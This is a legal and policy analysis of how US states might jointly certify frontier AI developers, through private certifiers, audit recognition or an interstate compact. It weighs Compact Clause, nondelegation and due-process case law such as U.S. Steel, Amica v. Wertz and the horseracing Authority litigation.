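*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a different incentive for developers to take part. Government would authorize and oversee private bodies to certify that developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to join would gain protection from tort liability, the duty to compensate people for wrongful harm, when a customer misuses their models. For example, a developer whose model helped a fraudster could have a defence against the victim's claim.

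Government could authorize several bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Ball argues that nobody yet knows the right approach, so several should be tried at once. He would also regulate companies rather than individual models, because developers change model weights almost weekly and thresholds based on training soon go out of date. A company-wide certificate would suit several states better than a certificate for one version of a model, because the model might change before a second state reviewed it.

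Several states could each enact the statutory scheme that Ball describes. If four states authorized the same private body, it would in practice certify for all four without any agreement between them. But each legislature can normally limit liability only for claims under its own law, so a developer with customers in every state could still be sued under the laws of the other 46. The scheme would therefore give developers little protection when only a few states had joined and more as others did, which is a serious obstacle to getting it started.

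Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow when he published the paper, has taken a related idea to state legislatures. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* names Fathom as the sponsor of SB 813. Pluribus News' *California nonprofit pushes voluntary AI safety certification legislation* reports similar bills in at least four states, modelled on Underwriters Laboratories, the private body that has certified electrical products for more than a century. The bills' promoters present certification as an alternative to state regulation of developers.

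Liability protection is the main reward for developers in Ball's scheme, but its removal from SB 813 suggests that it is hard to pass. A law without it is easier for other states to copy because it doesn't threaten injured people's claims, though it also gives developers much less reason to volunteer. Without that protection, a purely voluntary version of the scheme would probably depend on customers or insurers to create demand.

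### The call for a negotiated pace

Mills (2026) reports in *AI Regulation Push Demands Verified Development Pacing* that state AI policy leaders from California, Illinois and New York jointly called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" on 4 September 2026. Under the framework, developers and policymakers would negotiate a shared pace of development, and independent third parties would verify that companies kept to it. It would also include a common standard for reporting "misalignment incidents". Mills refers to the group as legislators but names none of them, so it is unclear how much support the call has in the three state governments.

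The proposal comes from the three states with frontier AI laws and would have one verifier work in all of them. Compliance with it would be much harder to verify than compliance with a safety framework, because an auditor would need to know how much computing power each company was using, what it was training and how much its own AI systems were speeding up its research. None of the three states requires developers to disclose all of this.

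States can legislate without a federal statute, so Mills overstates the limit in writing that state governments currently lack the authority to impose enforcement on "federally unregulated AI development". But state agencies do lack statutes on the pace of development, and until a legislature passes one, the framework could bind only developers that agreed to it by contract. Even with such a contract, competitors that jointly limit their output may break antitrust law. Ball notes that companies may need an intermediary even to share safety information lawfully. A joint statement by state politicians would not protect the companies, so the three states would need to authorize and supervise any pacing agreement by law.

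### Fragmentation and the easiest auditor

The three state laws share their main thresholds and definitions, and Latham & Watkins expect existing compliance programmes to need only modest adjustments for everything except the audit. Industry lawyers object that state action multiplies rules, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) places the Illinois law in an "emerging patchwork" of state requirements. For frontier developers, that description overstates the present difficulty. It could become accurate if several states adopted audit duties with different standards and no recognition clauses, which is a good reason to write the clauses early.

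The more serious worry is audit quality, because developers choose and pay their auditors. If every state accepted every other state's auditors, an audit firm could seek approval in the most lenient state and sell its reports everywhere. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that a registry without clear standards "will promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality", according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal. She was opposing AB 1405 on behalf of businesses while the committee was still amending it, but the enacted law does not fully resolve her concern. It requires auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and there may be few for frontier AI.

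Accreditation has not eliminated this problem in insurance. Life insurers moved large liabilities to affiliated companies, known as captives, in states with lighter rules on reserves. The practice grew for years before regulators, working through the NAIC, tightened the rules and brought some captives within the accreditation standards. A group of AI regulators should expect developers' lawyers to find similar gaps, and would need to close them faster.

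Even without shared recognition, developers could seek out the most lenient auditors. This could begin in Illinois in 2028, when developers may choose any firm that meets a loosely worded test of competence. Conditional recognition would reduce the danger, because if a state approved weak auditors, other states could stop accepting their reports. The conditions would have to cover the auditors' actual work as well as the wording of the home state's law. Checking that work takes staff, money and access to confidential reports, which each state would have to secure for itself under parallel statutes.

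## An interstate compact with its own certifying commission

An interstate compact is an agreement that each member state enacts as law and that binds the members like a contract. Through a compact, states could create a shared commission with its own experts to check auditors' work, set a standard for frontier models, examine developers and issue certificates. As of December 2026, no state legislator appears to have introduced a compact for certifying AI. Each of the frontier AI laws and bills that CSIS lists comes from a single state.

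In *A Prophylactic Approach to Compact Constitutionality* (2023), Crocker counts more than 200 interstate compacts, on subjects from boundaries to criminal law. Nearly all compacts settled boundaries until 1921, when New York and New Jersey created the authority that runs their port. States have since used compacts to set up many permanent agencies, and an AI certifier would be an agency of this kind. Whether it needs a vote in Congress depends mainly on how much control its member states give up.

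### From identical statutes to a certificate

Officials from the interested states would first negotiate a text, often through a joint commission appointed by their governors, according to *US Interstate Compacts*, a Law Library of Congress guide. Each legislature would then enact that text. The Interstate Commission for Juveniles' *Chapter 1.2.1 Interstate Compacts are Formal Agreements Between States* explains that, in contract terms, presenting the bill to the legislatures is the offer, enacting it is the acceptance, and the joint scheme is what each state receives in return. A legislature that rewrites important terms has not accepted the same offer. Later amendments normally need every member's agreement too, so the text should leave detailed test methods to the commission, which could revise them as models change.

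A compact usually takes effect once a stated number of states have enacted it. The Multistate Tax Compact, completed in 1966, required seven states and reached that number in August 1967. Such a threshold means that no state has to run the scheme alone. An AI compact could begin with California, New York and Illinois, but those three states would have to pay for the entire technical staff.

Each member state would then appoint a commissioner. The tax compact gives the seats to the heads of the state tax agencies, so the commissioners run the agencies that carry out their joint decisions. On that model, California might send the head of its Government Operations Agency, and New York the head of the frontier AI office in its Department of Financial Services. The commissioners would hire staff, publish a draft standard, take comments and vote on it. The compact would have to specify whether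 each state has one vote and how large a majority a standard needs.

Suppose a developer then applies for a certificate for a new model. It pays a fee and submits its safety framework, its test results and a description of its security. The commission's staff, or an auditor the commission has accredited, test the model and interview the developer's employees. They find that the model meets the standard for biological risks but that an outsider could copy its weights too easily. The commission refuses the certificate and gives its reasons. The developer can fix the problem and apply again, or it can appeal, first to a panel whose members took no part in the decision and then to a court named in the compact.

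A refusal would have only the consequences that the members' laws attach to it, and the simplest arrangement would be to leave enforcement to each member's attorney general. The tax commission works in a similar way. At a state's request, it audits a company and may demand documents and witnesses, but it cannot punish a company that refuses. It has to ask for a court order, which the courts of any member that has adopted the compact's audit article can issue. An AI commission with the same powers could seek access to records in California for an audit that Illinois had requested, if both legislatures had agreed to the arrangement.

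### Product approval under the insurance compact

The closest working model is the Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Compact, whose commission approves life insurance, annuities, disability income insurance and long-term care insurance. States generally require insurers to get a policy's wording approved before selling it. Without the compact, a company selling the same policy in 40 states has to make 40 filings and may have to change the wording for each. The compact lets the company file once with the commission and, if the policy is approved, sell it in every participating state where the company is licensed.

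The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which accredits state insurance departments, developed the compact in the early 2000s. The compact would take effect once 26 states, or states with 40 per cent of the relevant premiums, had joined. It reached that threshold in 2006, and its commission accepted its first filings the next year. Each member state has one seat on the commission, normally held by its insurance commissioner, and two-thirds of the members must vote for a uniform standard to adopt it. An insurer whose policy the commission rejects has 30 days to appeal to a review panel.

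A member state can opt out of a standard by statute or by regulation. The statute needs no particular justification, but a regulator has to find that the standard does not reasonably protect the state's residents and explain why local conditions call for something different. If a state does neither, the standard applies there. Insurers may also file with each state separately instead of with the commission, so the commission has to attract their business by being quicker or cheaper.

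The compact has operated for nearly two decades without congressional consent. More than 40 states have joined, but California and New York have long stayed out. Large states lose more than small ones by pooling control, because they can already afford specialist staff and companies cannot easily leave their markets. This is a discouraging precedent for frontier AI, since California and New York would be the most valuable members.

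The comparison fails in two further respects. First, the insurance commission's approval is valuable because state laws already bar the sale of unapproved policies. No state bars the sale of uncertified AI models, so an AI commission of the same design could offer developers little beyond one audit that met Illinois's requirement, if Illinois amended its law to say so, and perhaps a stronger position in court. Second, the McCarran-Ferguson Act makes it hard to argue that a joint insurance regulator intrudes on federal authority, and AI has no equivalent statute.

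### When states need the consent of Congress

The Compact Clause of the Constitution bars states from entering "into any Agreement or Compact with another State, or with a foreign Power" without "the Consent of Congress". In *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), a dispute over a boundary the two states had fixed some 90 years earlier, the Supreme Court held that the clause does not cover every agreement between states. Justice Stephen Field gave examples of agreements that could not concern the federal government, such as a state's purchase of land within its own borders from another state, or a joint effort to drain a malarial district. He concluded that the clause was aimed at any combination "tending to the increase of political power in the States" where the increase "may encroach upon or interfere with the just supremacy of the United States". The Court did not need this reasoning to decide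 the case, because it found that Congress had consented, but later courts adopted it as the test.

The 1893 test matters for a certifier because the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to a permanent multistate agency in *United States Steel Corp. v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978). U.S. Steel and other large companies had sued in 1972 on behalf of all businesses facing the commission's audits. They noted that Congress had never approved the compact, and argued that the test should apply only to agreements between two states that created no permanent agency. Seven justices disagreed. They held that the test was whether the compact increased the states' power in relation to the federal government, and that neither the number of members nor the existence of a permanent body mattered in itself. The justices accepted that the compact might strengthen the states' bargaining position against companies,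 but said the clause did not concern that kind of power.

Three features of the compact were decisive. It did not authorize the states to do anything they could not do separately. The commission held no sovereign power, since its rules had no force in a state until that state chose to adopt them. And each state could withdraw at any time by repealing its statute. By the time of the decision, four states, including Illinois, had withdrawn, and California had joined.

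The Court also considered the commission's power to seek documents, the feature most relevant to AI audits. The companies argued that this power let the commission reach further than the states could separately. Justice Lewis Powell answered that the audit article amounted to matching state laws, each letting the other states' auditors use its courts. The Court had already upheld a similar arrangement for witnesses in criminal cases. An AI commission could probably therefore have the same power without congressional consent.

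The Court added further considerations in *Northeast Bancorp v. Board of Governors, FRS* (1985). Connecticut and Massachusetts had each passed a law that let bank holding companies from elsewhere in New England buy local banks if the buyer's home state offered the same right in return. The states had cooperated in preparing the laws, but the Court doubted that they had made a compact. It looked for four signs of one, which the Congressional Research Service (2022) calls the test's "classic indicia": a joint body, laws that depend on action by the other state, a limit on each state's freedom to change or repeal its law, and a requirement that the states reciprocate. Crocker thinks this part of the opinion was not binding, since the Court went on to hold that a federal banking statute had removed any conflict with federal power, but lower courts have followed it.

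Practitioners often reduce these cases to the rule that a compact needs no congressional consent if it does only what the states could do on their own. APHSA's *Compacts Intersection with State Law* (2024) gives this advice to state human services agencies. The rule fairly summarizes the main point of *U.S. Steel*, but designing a strong commission around it is risky because the Court also relied on the members' freedom to reject rules and leave. It did not say how it would have ruled without that freedom.

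### Three designs for an AI commission

Suppose California, New York and Illinois want a joint commission and are choosing among three designs. In design A, the commission writes standards and publishes its assessments, but nothing it does has legal effect until a state adopts it. In design B, its certificates are valid in all three states. A state can opt out of any standard and leave at any time. In design C, all three states ban the sale of uncertified frontier models. No state can opt out, and a state can leave only if the others agree.

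If the commission refuses to certify a model because its weights are poorly protected, the developer can keep selling the model under design A. California officials might investigate after reading the assessment, but they would act under California law. Under design B, the developer cannot use a certificate to meet the duties the three states have linked to it, though it might meet them another way. Under design C, the developer cannot sell the model in states with about a fifth of the US population, and a governor cannot admit the model on their own authority even if their state disagrees with the refusal.

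| Factor | A: advisory standards | B: shared certificates with opt-out | C: joint ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could each state act alone? | Yes | Yes; each could accept an outside certificate | Each could enact its own ban, but not bind the others to theirs |
| Can a state reject the standards? | Yes; they need its adoption | Yes, by opting out | No |
| Can a state leave freely? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Signs of a compact in *Northeast Bancorp* | A joint body | A joint body and reciprocal acceptance | All four |
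| Congressional consent | Almost certainly unnecessary | Probably unnecessary | Probably necessary |

Design A's commission would have less power than the tax commission in *U.S. Steel*, which could audit companies and seek documents. The three states could add that power and still have a close precedent. The design's benefits are limited because each state would still have to adopt every new standard, but it would give the states a shared expert staff. It could also let them share developers' confidential reports, which otherwise stay with the officials of the state that receives them. The tax compact let the commission disclose what it learned in an audit only as the requesting state's law allowed, and an AI compact could set the same limit.

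Design B satisfies the factors in *U.S. Steel*, but less clearly. The tax commission's rules had no force until a state adopted them, while a certificate under design B is valid unless a state has opted out. A court could treat this difference as a formality because each state keeps the final decision, or it could find that officials who must act to escape a standard lack "complete freedom" to reject it. The insurance compact has the same default and still operates, which is some reassurance, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on it. The states could strengthen their position by letting a member opt out without giving reasons and suspend a certificate within its borders in an emergency.

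In design C, consent is probably necessary because of the commission's power rather than the ban. The commission would decide who may sell frontier models in three large markets, and no member could overrule it or leave. That is hard to describe as anything but a delegation of sovereign power. Each state could enact the ban separately, subject to the other constitutional limits on state regulation of commerce, and if each remained free to repeal it, the arrangement would resemble design B. In the nearest historical example, New York and New Jersey created a Waterfront Commission in 1953 that licensed port workers and investigated crime, and Congress approved the compact. But the Court in *U.S. Steel* warned against drawing firm conclusions from such practice, because states may ask for approval out of caution.

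A defender of design C could reply that even a joint ban doesn't threaten federal supremacy, because Congress could still override it by statute. The reasoning in *U.S. Steel* gives that reply some support, and a court might accept it. But the states would be taking a large risk. A developer that lost access to three states would have a strong reason to sue, and if the court found that the compact needed congressional consent, it could invalidate both the ban and the commission's past decisions. *U.S. Steel* took six years to reach a final ruling. The drafters could limit the damage with a clause that preserved the commission's advisory functions if a court struck down the binding ones.

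The freedom that lets states avoid seeking Congress's consent also makes a compact less reliable. The Interstate Commission for Juveniles notes that an agreement states can alter unilaterally will generally not be enforceable as a contract between them. The tax compact, for example, offered businesses a choice of formulas for dividing their income among states, and California later passed a law removing that choice. Gillette and other companies argued that the compact still bound California. In *The Gillette Company v. California Franchise Tax Board* (2015), the California Supreme Court held that the compact was not a binding agreement and that the legislature could depart from it. Under design A or B, a developer could similarly spend heavily on a certificate that a member state later stopped honouring.

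### Whether the test leaves the clause any work

Crocker criticizes the Court's test for leaving the Compact Clause with almost no independent effect. An agreement that interfered with federal supremacy would already be invalid under preemption or the separation of federal and state powers. She draws this point from the law professor Michael Greve, who found it hard to imagine an agreement that the clause alone would stop. The record supports them. The Supreme Court has never struck down an agreement between states for lack of congressional consent, and scholars have found only one court that did. In 2015 a Missouri trial judge ruled in two paragraphs that the state's membership in a school testing consortium was unlawful, and the appeal ended without a decision on the merits because Missouri had already left.

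Justice Byron White made a similar argument in his *U.S. Steel* dissent, which Justice Harry Blackmun joined. White thought the Compact Clause must forbid states to agree on some things that each could do alone, or it would serve no purpose beyond that of the Commerce Clause. He would have required congressional consent wherever an agreement could affect a demonstrated federal interest. He found such an interest in the long conflict between Congress and the tax commission. Members of Congress had introduced bills to approve the compact 12 times without success, while the commission had boasted of "bottling up" a rival federal bill and opposed a tax treaty with Britain. He also called it "pure fantasy" to think that 21 states would have arrived at identical rules and audits without an agreement.

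The majority answered that almost everything states do together touches some federal interest, so White's approach would send nearly every joint project and set of matching laws to Congress. It accepted that states may lobby more effectively as a group, but Congress could still pass any law it wanted. The Congressional Research Service likewise says the test does not depend on whether a compact makes states more influential in general. Crocker's own analysis partly supports the majority, because she finds that the alternatives scholars have proposed are no better at separating harmless agreements from dangerous ones. For example, *The Compact Clause* (2007), in the *Harvard Law Review*, urged the Court to replace its effects test with one based on categories if anyone challenged the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon trading scheme that northeastern states had begun negotiating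 in 2003. The initiative has since operated for years without congressional consent, and the Court has kept its test.

The majority's position seems better when states keep control of their own decisions, but it is less persuasive when they give up that control. If three states can bind themselves indefinitely to a joint regulator, voters in each state can no longer change the policy by electing a new legislature. Congress is a natural body to consider whether that is acceptable, partly because the results may also affect other states.

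The disagreement matters for AI because the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as pending before two House committees, would make a federal interest easy to show. Under the majority's test, an unenacted bill does not make a state compact unlawful, just as years of failed tax bills did not. The bill would be strong evidence under White's test that even design B needed Congress's consent. Today's Supreme Court might be more receptive to an argument from the words "any Agreement or Compact" than it was in 1978, though it has shown no sign of reopening the question. Cautious states could build design A first and add binding certificates later.

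### What consent would change

Congress can consent before or after the states make their agreement. It can also consent by implication, as it did in *Virginia v. Tennessee* by using the disputed boundary to draw judicial and electoral districts. Implied consent requires some action that treats the agreement as valid, so an AI commission could not claim it merely because Congress had been told of the compact and had done nothing.

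Congressional consent can also make an interstate compact federal law. In *Cuyler v. Adams* (1981), a Pennsylvania prisoner whom New Jersey wanted to put on trial claimed a right to a hearing before his transfer. His claim depended on the Interstate Agreement on Detainers, which governs such transfers. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the agreement had become federal law because Congress had authorized it and its subject was suitable for federal legislation. Federal courts were therefore not bound by Pennsylvania courts' interpretation of the agreement, and the prisoner won. Frontier AI would almost certainly count as a suitable subject because it is sold across the country. If Congress consented to a compact creating an AI commission, a developer in dispute with the commission could ask a federal court to interpret the compact, and the answer would be the same in every member state.

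Congressional consent would also make the members' promises more dependable. A compact that Congress has approved overrides conflicting state law, so a member could not keep its seat on the commission while passing a statute that ignored the commission's certificates. If Congress had approved the tax compact, Gillette would have had a much stronger case. Consent can answer some Commerce Clause objections too, if Congress makes clear that it means to allow what the states are doing.

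In exchange, the states would have to accept any conditions Congress attached to its consent, a power the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Cuyler*. Congress can also keep the right to change or repeal its approval, as it did for the Waterfront Commission. For an AI compact, it might require a federal member on the commission, CAISI access to the test results, or an exemption for models that the armed forces buy. The states may not object to all of these, since a federal member could give the commission access to classified information about threats, which no state agency could easily obtain.

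Congress could also consent in advance. The agreement in *Cuyler* relied on the Crime Control Consent Act of 1934, which gave states general permission to make agreements to cooperate against crime. Congress did the same for highway safety in 1958. A section in a federal AI statute could likewise authorize states to form compacts for auditing and certifying frontier models, with limits on what a commission could do. States would know those limits before they negotiated, so they could choose design C without waiting years for a separate vote. Advance consent would still require an act of Congress, which a President who opposed state regulation could veto.

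Crocker proposes a lighter procedure. States could submit an agreement to Congress, and if Congress did nothing within a set period, its silence would count as consent. Submission would be optional, but it would protect states from later lawsuits. This would suit design B particularly well, because its sponsors have a good argument that they do not need consent but cannot be certain. Congress has not passed the statute needed to create the procedure.

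### How a member could leave

A state's right to leave a compact affects both the need for Congress's consent and the value of a certificate. The U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. New Jersey* (2023) settled whether a state may leave when the compact does not mention withdrawal. When the two states set up the Waterfront Commission, about 70 per cent of the port's workers were on the New York side. By 2018, according to New Jersey, more than 80 per cent of the working hours were on its side. New Jersey concluded that the commission had become an obstacle to jobs and passed a law to withdraw. New York objected that neither state could leave without the other's agreement.

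The Court ruled unanimously that New Jersey could withdraw from the Waterfront compact. Either party can normally end a contract that requires continuing performance for an indefinite time, and the Court applied the same rule to the compact. It added that states do not lightly give up their power to protect people and property within their borders, so courts should not infer a permanent surrender of that power from a compact's silence. The rule does not cover compacts that fix boundaries, divide water or transfer property. An AI commission would exercise continuing regulatory power and transfer no property, so a member state could almost certainly leave if the commission's compact did not address withdrawal. Congress had approved the Waterfront compact, so congressional consent does not by itself prevent a state from withdrawing.

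States can write a different withdrawal rule into a compact. The Court cited a river basin compact that lets a member leave only after 100 years, and another that continues until both legislatures and Congress agree to end it. Design C would need such a clause, which would be one of the main reasons for seeking consent.

For an AI commission, free withdrawal with a notice period seems preferable. A year's notice would give developers time to learn what the departing state required, and a court would probably not regard such a short delay as a surrender of sovereignty. The compact could also keep existing certificates valid until they expired, with an exception for models that later prove dangerous. The insurance compact generally does the same for policies approved before a state leaves. Without such terms, one election could suddenly invalidate certificates in the largest member state. The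 remaining member states, rather than the commission, should have the right to enforce these terms. A federal appeals court held that New Jersey was immune from the Waterfront Commission's lawsuit, and New York could bring the dispute to the Supreme Court only because it was a state.

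## Limits on handing state power to a joint or private body

An interstate agreement that needs no vote in Congress can still violate a member state's constitution. State constitutions give lawmaking power to the legislature, and courts infer that the legislature may not hand it to someone else. This rule, called the nondelegation doctrine, differs from state to state, so a commission serving three states has to satisfy three versions. Some state courts also apply their version more strictly than federal courts apply the federal one.

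### A suicide clause in Colorado

The clearest warning for a joint certifier is *Amica Life Insurance Company v. Wertz* (2020), a Colorado Supreme Court case about the insurance product compact. In January 2014, Amica issued Martin Fisher a $500,000 life insurance policy that named Michael Wertz as the beneficiary and excluded suicide within two years. The compact's commission allowed two-year exclusions, but a Colorado statute barred life insurers from denying claims for suicides after a policy's first year. Fisher killed himself in March 2015, in the policy's second year, and Amica refused to pay Wertz.

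Colorado had joined the compact in 2004 through a statute that gave the commission's standards "the force and effect of law". Amica argued that the two-year standard therefore overrode the one-year rule, and a federal trial court agreed. On appeal, the Tenth Circuit asked the Colorado Supreme Court whether the state's legislature could delegate the power to override a state statute. The Colorado court held that it could not. The legislature may let an agency work out the details of a law if there are adequate standards and safeguards, but only the legislature can override its own statute.

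Amica, supported by the commission and the national association of insurance regulators, replied that Colorado could have opted out of the standard. The court doubted that this safeguard worked, because a standard could take effect while the legislature was not in session. An opt-out would also have applied only to the future, so the improper standard would have stayed in force until Colorado opted out. The court found it irrelevant that Colorado's insurance commissioner sat on the commission and might have voted for the standard, because he could not change a statute either.

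The lack of congressional consent mattered to the result. Amica cited cases in which a compact had overridden state law, but Congress had approved each of those compacts, so they had the force of federal law. Without such approval, the court saw no reason why Colorado could give an interstate body powers that it could not give its own agencies. The court limited its decision to standards that conflict with Colorado statutes and expressed no opinion on other kinds of compact.

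In *Interstate Insurance Compact Dealt Blow in Colorado Decision* (2020), Squire Patton Boggs called the ruling "stunning" and thought it put the compact's product standards in question in Colorado. That goes a little too far, because a standard that contradicts no Colorado statute would not have the same defect. But the ruling does expose a weakness in certificates that several states share, because an insurer that had followed the commission's standard exactly still lost the protection it expected.

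In the same way, if New York joined a commission whose standard allowed 15 days to report a safety incident, an AI developer that reported on the tenth day would be within the commission's deadline but could still violate the RAISE Act's 72-hour rule. New York's courts don't have to follow Colorado's, but they might rule the same way.

New York's legislature could reduce the risk by writing the flexibility into the RAISE Act. The Colorado court distinguished a speed-limit law that let the highways department replace a statutory limit if a traffic study found the limit unreasonable or unsafe. New York could similarly keep 72 hours as the default but let the commission choose another period, within a stated range, after finding that the change would not delay the response to a dangerous incident. The commission would then be applying New York's statute rather than overriding it.

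### When a state challenges its own compact

In *West Virginia ex rel. Dyer v. Sims* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a nondelegation challenge to an interstate commission. Eight states had created the commission through a compact, with congressional consent, to control pollution in the Ohio River. It could order cities and companies to comply with limits on sewage disposal. West Virginia's auditor refused to release the state's contribution, and the state's highest court sided with him, holding that the compact unlawfully delegated the police power and, in effect, committed future legislatures to keep paying.

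The US Supreme Court reversed, holding that no member state could nullify the agreement on its own or be the final judge of its meaning. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the decision, states may delegate their police power to a compact commission. Under this agreement, no order could take effect against a city or company unless most of the commissioners from its state agreed, a limit that an AI compact could adopt.

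The justices in *Dyer v. Sims* disagreed about how a federal court could overrule a state court on the state's own constitution. Jackson objected in his concurrence that West Virginia was trying to "read herself out of this interstate Compact" after persuading other states to join and Congress to consent. Justice Stanley Reed, also concurring, thought the Court had to accept the state court's interpretation of the state constitution unless it was a plain evasion of federal law. He would have relied instead on the supremacy of a compact that Congress had approved.

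Some of the majority's language could cover compacts without congressional consent, and an AI commission could cite it in its defense. The argument is probably weak, since Jackson also referred specifically to compacts "consented to by Congress". The members' freedom to reject standards helps a compact avoid the need for congressional consent, but it also weakens any claim that they made a binding promise, and it did not save the insurance standard in Colorado. States could therefore have a good reason to seek consent even when the Compact Clause does not require it.

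### Commissions, private certifiers and changing standards

A state that gives power to a joint public commission usually has to make the main policy choices itself and provide safeguards against arbitrary decisions. In *Stofer v. Motor Vehicle Casualty Co.* (1977), the Illinois Supreme Court looked for a statute that identified the people and activities to be regulated, the harm to be prevented and the means available to the regulator. A law that covered developers training models with more than 10^26 operations, defined the catastrophic harms and listed the tests and security measures the commission could require would do much better on that test than one telling a commission to "make AI safe." The law should also require published reasons, allow appeals to a court and provide that a member state's statutes prevail over the commission's standards.

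Courts tend to be more suspicious of private certifiers, which voters cannot remove and which may profit from their decisions. In *Fink v. Cole* (1951), New York's highest court held that the legislature could not delegate its power to license racehorse owners, trainers and jockeys to the Jockey Club, a private corporation. A private AI certifier whose refusal barred a model from New York would be in much the same position.

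The Texas Supreme Court set out eight factors for judging delegations of state power to private bodies in *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997), a case about a foundation that charged cotton growers for pest control. The factors include whether a public body reviews the private body's decisions, whether the private body has a financial interest in those decisions, and whether it both writes rules and applies them to individuals. A certifier could satisfy most of the factors if a state agency approved its tests, could reverse its decisions, and renewed its authority only for fixed periods.

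California's SB 813 raises little nondelegation concern, because the private verifiers it designates cannot bind a developer. The concern would grow if California made verification compulsory, as the Government Operations Agency's November report proposes. If developers could not release a model without passing the verifiers' tests, the agency should approve each test procedure before it is used.

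A different problem arises when a statute adopts an outside standard that its publisher will later revise. In *State v. Crawford* (1919), the Kansas Supreme Court struck down a law that required electrical wiring to follow the National Electrical Code, which a private organization periodically revised. A legislature can avoid that problem by adopting the edition published on a fixed date, but for frontier AI that edition could be obsolete before the first audit. It would usually be better for a state agency to consider each revision and adopt it after public comment.

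Some courts allow a law to adopt an outside body's future changes automatically if that body has its own reasons to be careful. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the California Supreme Court upheld a measure that tied firefighters' pay in Alhambra to pay in the city and county of Los Angeles. Alhambra had no control over those salaries, but Los Angeles had an ordinary employer's incentive not to overpay. An AI standard that many governments and large customers used for their own purposes would be easier to defend in California than one written mainly to trigger duties under state law.

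### Federal limits on private power

The federal cases on private delegation begin with *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had allowed the largest coal producers, together with a majority of miners, to set maximum hours for the whole industry. The US Supreme Court struck this down, partly because it let some companies regulate their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a revised law under which private boards proposed coal prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. Lower courts have since asked whether a private body works under the authority of a public agency.

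In 2025, the US Supreme Court took up the question again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. Telecommunications companies must contribute to a fund that helps pay for services in places such as rural areas, schools and libraries. A private company estimates the fund's needs and the industry's revenue, and the FCC uses those estimates to set the contribution rate. In an opinion by Justice Elena Kagan, quoted in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *What FCC v. Consumers’ Research Means for the Future* (2025), the Court upheld both Congress's delegation to the FCC and the FCC's reliance on the company by six votes to three. According to SCOTUSblog's *Schools, Health & Libraries Broadband Coalition v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), the FCC had kept all decision-making authority and used the company only for non-binding advice.

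That reasoning supports a federal AI certifier that tests models and recommends a result, but less so one that investigates and punishes developers itself. Litigation over horseracing tests that distinction. In 2020 Congress gave a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, power to write and enforce national rules for thoroughbred racing, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2022 that the oversight was too weak. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, for example, the FTC answered that it had no power to question the Authority's policy.

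Congress then gave the FTC power to cancel, add to or change the Authority's rules. The Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits all accept that this amendment fixed the rulemaking problem, but they disagree about enforcement. The Sixth Circuit upheld the Authority's powers in 2023 and again in December 2025, reasoning that the FTC could control enforcement by writing rules for it. The Eighth Circuit also upheld them, but the US Supreme Court later told it to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*.

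In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan (2026) held for the Fifth Circuit that the enforcement provisions were unconstitutional. The Authority could issue subpoenas, search premises, impose fines and sue without the FTC's permission. Duncan compared this to a city that let car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, with the police reviewing the fines afterwards. The FTC could reverse a penalty, but it could not undo a search and had no role in the Authority's lawsuits.

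FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit has put its decision on hold while the case continues, so the Authority still operates in most of the states under that court. By late August 2026, petitions from both the Fifth and Sixth Circuit cases were pending before the US Supreme Court. The Sixth Circuit has a point that the FTC could write rules requiring the Authority to get FTC approval before a search or lawsuit, but until it writes them, the Authority acts on its own judgement. Congress could satisfy either court by requiring a public official to approve each search, penalty and lawsuit by an AI certifier.

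These decisions limit Congress because the federal Constitution places federal legislative power in Congress and executive power in the President. It leaves each state largely free to divide power within its own government. State courts can adopt the federal reasoning, but they do not have to. Courts would therefore judge a private certifier created by Illinois under the Illinois constitution first, and they could strike it down even if the Supreme Court upheld the horseracing Authority.

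The Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process, or fair procedure, limits a state's ability to give power to self-interested private parties. In *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Co. v. Roberge* (1928), the US Supreme Court struck down a Seattle rule that let neighbours block a home for the elderly poor. The neighbours could refuse for any reason, and no official could overrule them. A state that let established AI companies veto a new competitor would be open to the same objection.

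### Conflicts of interest, hearings and appeals

Due process also requires an impartial decision-maker. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), independent optometrists on an Alabama board were to decide whether optometrists employed by a large chain could keep practising. The board's members stood to gain customers if their rivals lost, and the US Supreme Court agreed with the lower court that they could not fairly hear the case. For the same reason, employees or shareholders of one frontier developer should not vote on another's certificate. They could still give technical evidence, which may be necessary because few people have the expertise.

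A challenger needs evidence of such a conflict. Duncan rejected the due process claim against the horseracing Authority because the challengers had not shown that its directors had a financial interest in regulating competitors. A certifier paid by the developer is instead biased towards approval, and the people most likely to be harmed are not parties to the decision. A public agency therefore needs to check a sample of approvals as well as hear appeals against refusals.

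Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much procedure is required by weighing the private interest, the risk of a mistaken decision, the likely value of further safeguards and the government's interest. A refusal that keeps a model off the market could cost its developer a great deal, so the developer should normally see the evidence and answer it before the commission decides. In an emergency, the hearing can come later. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the US Supreme Court accepted New York's immediate suspension of a harness-racing trainer after a drug test on his horse, but held that the state had to provide a prompt hearing afterwards. An AI commission could similarly suspend a certificate at once if a model helped users build weapons, provided that it heard the developer within days.

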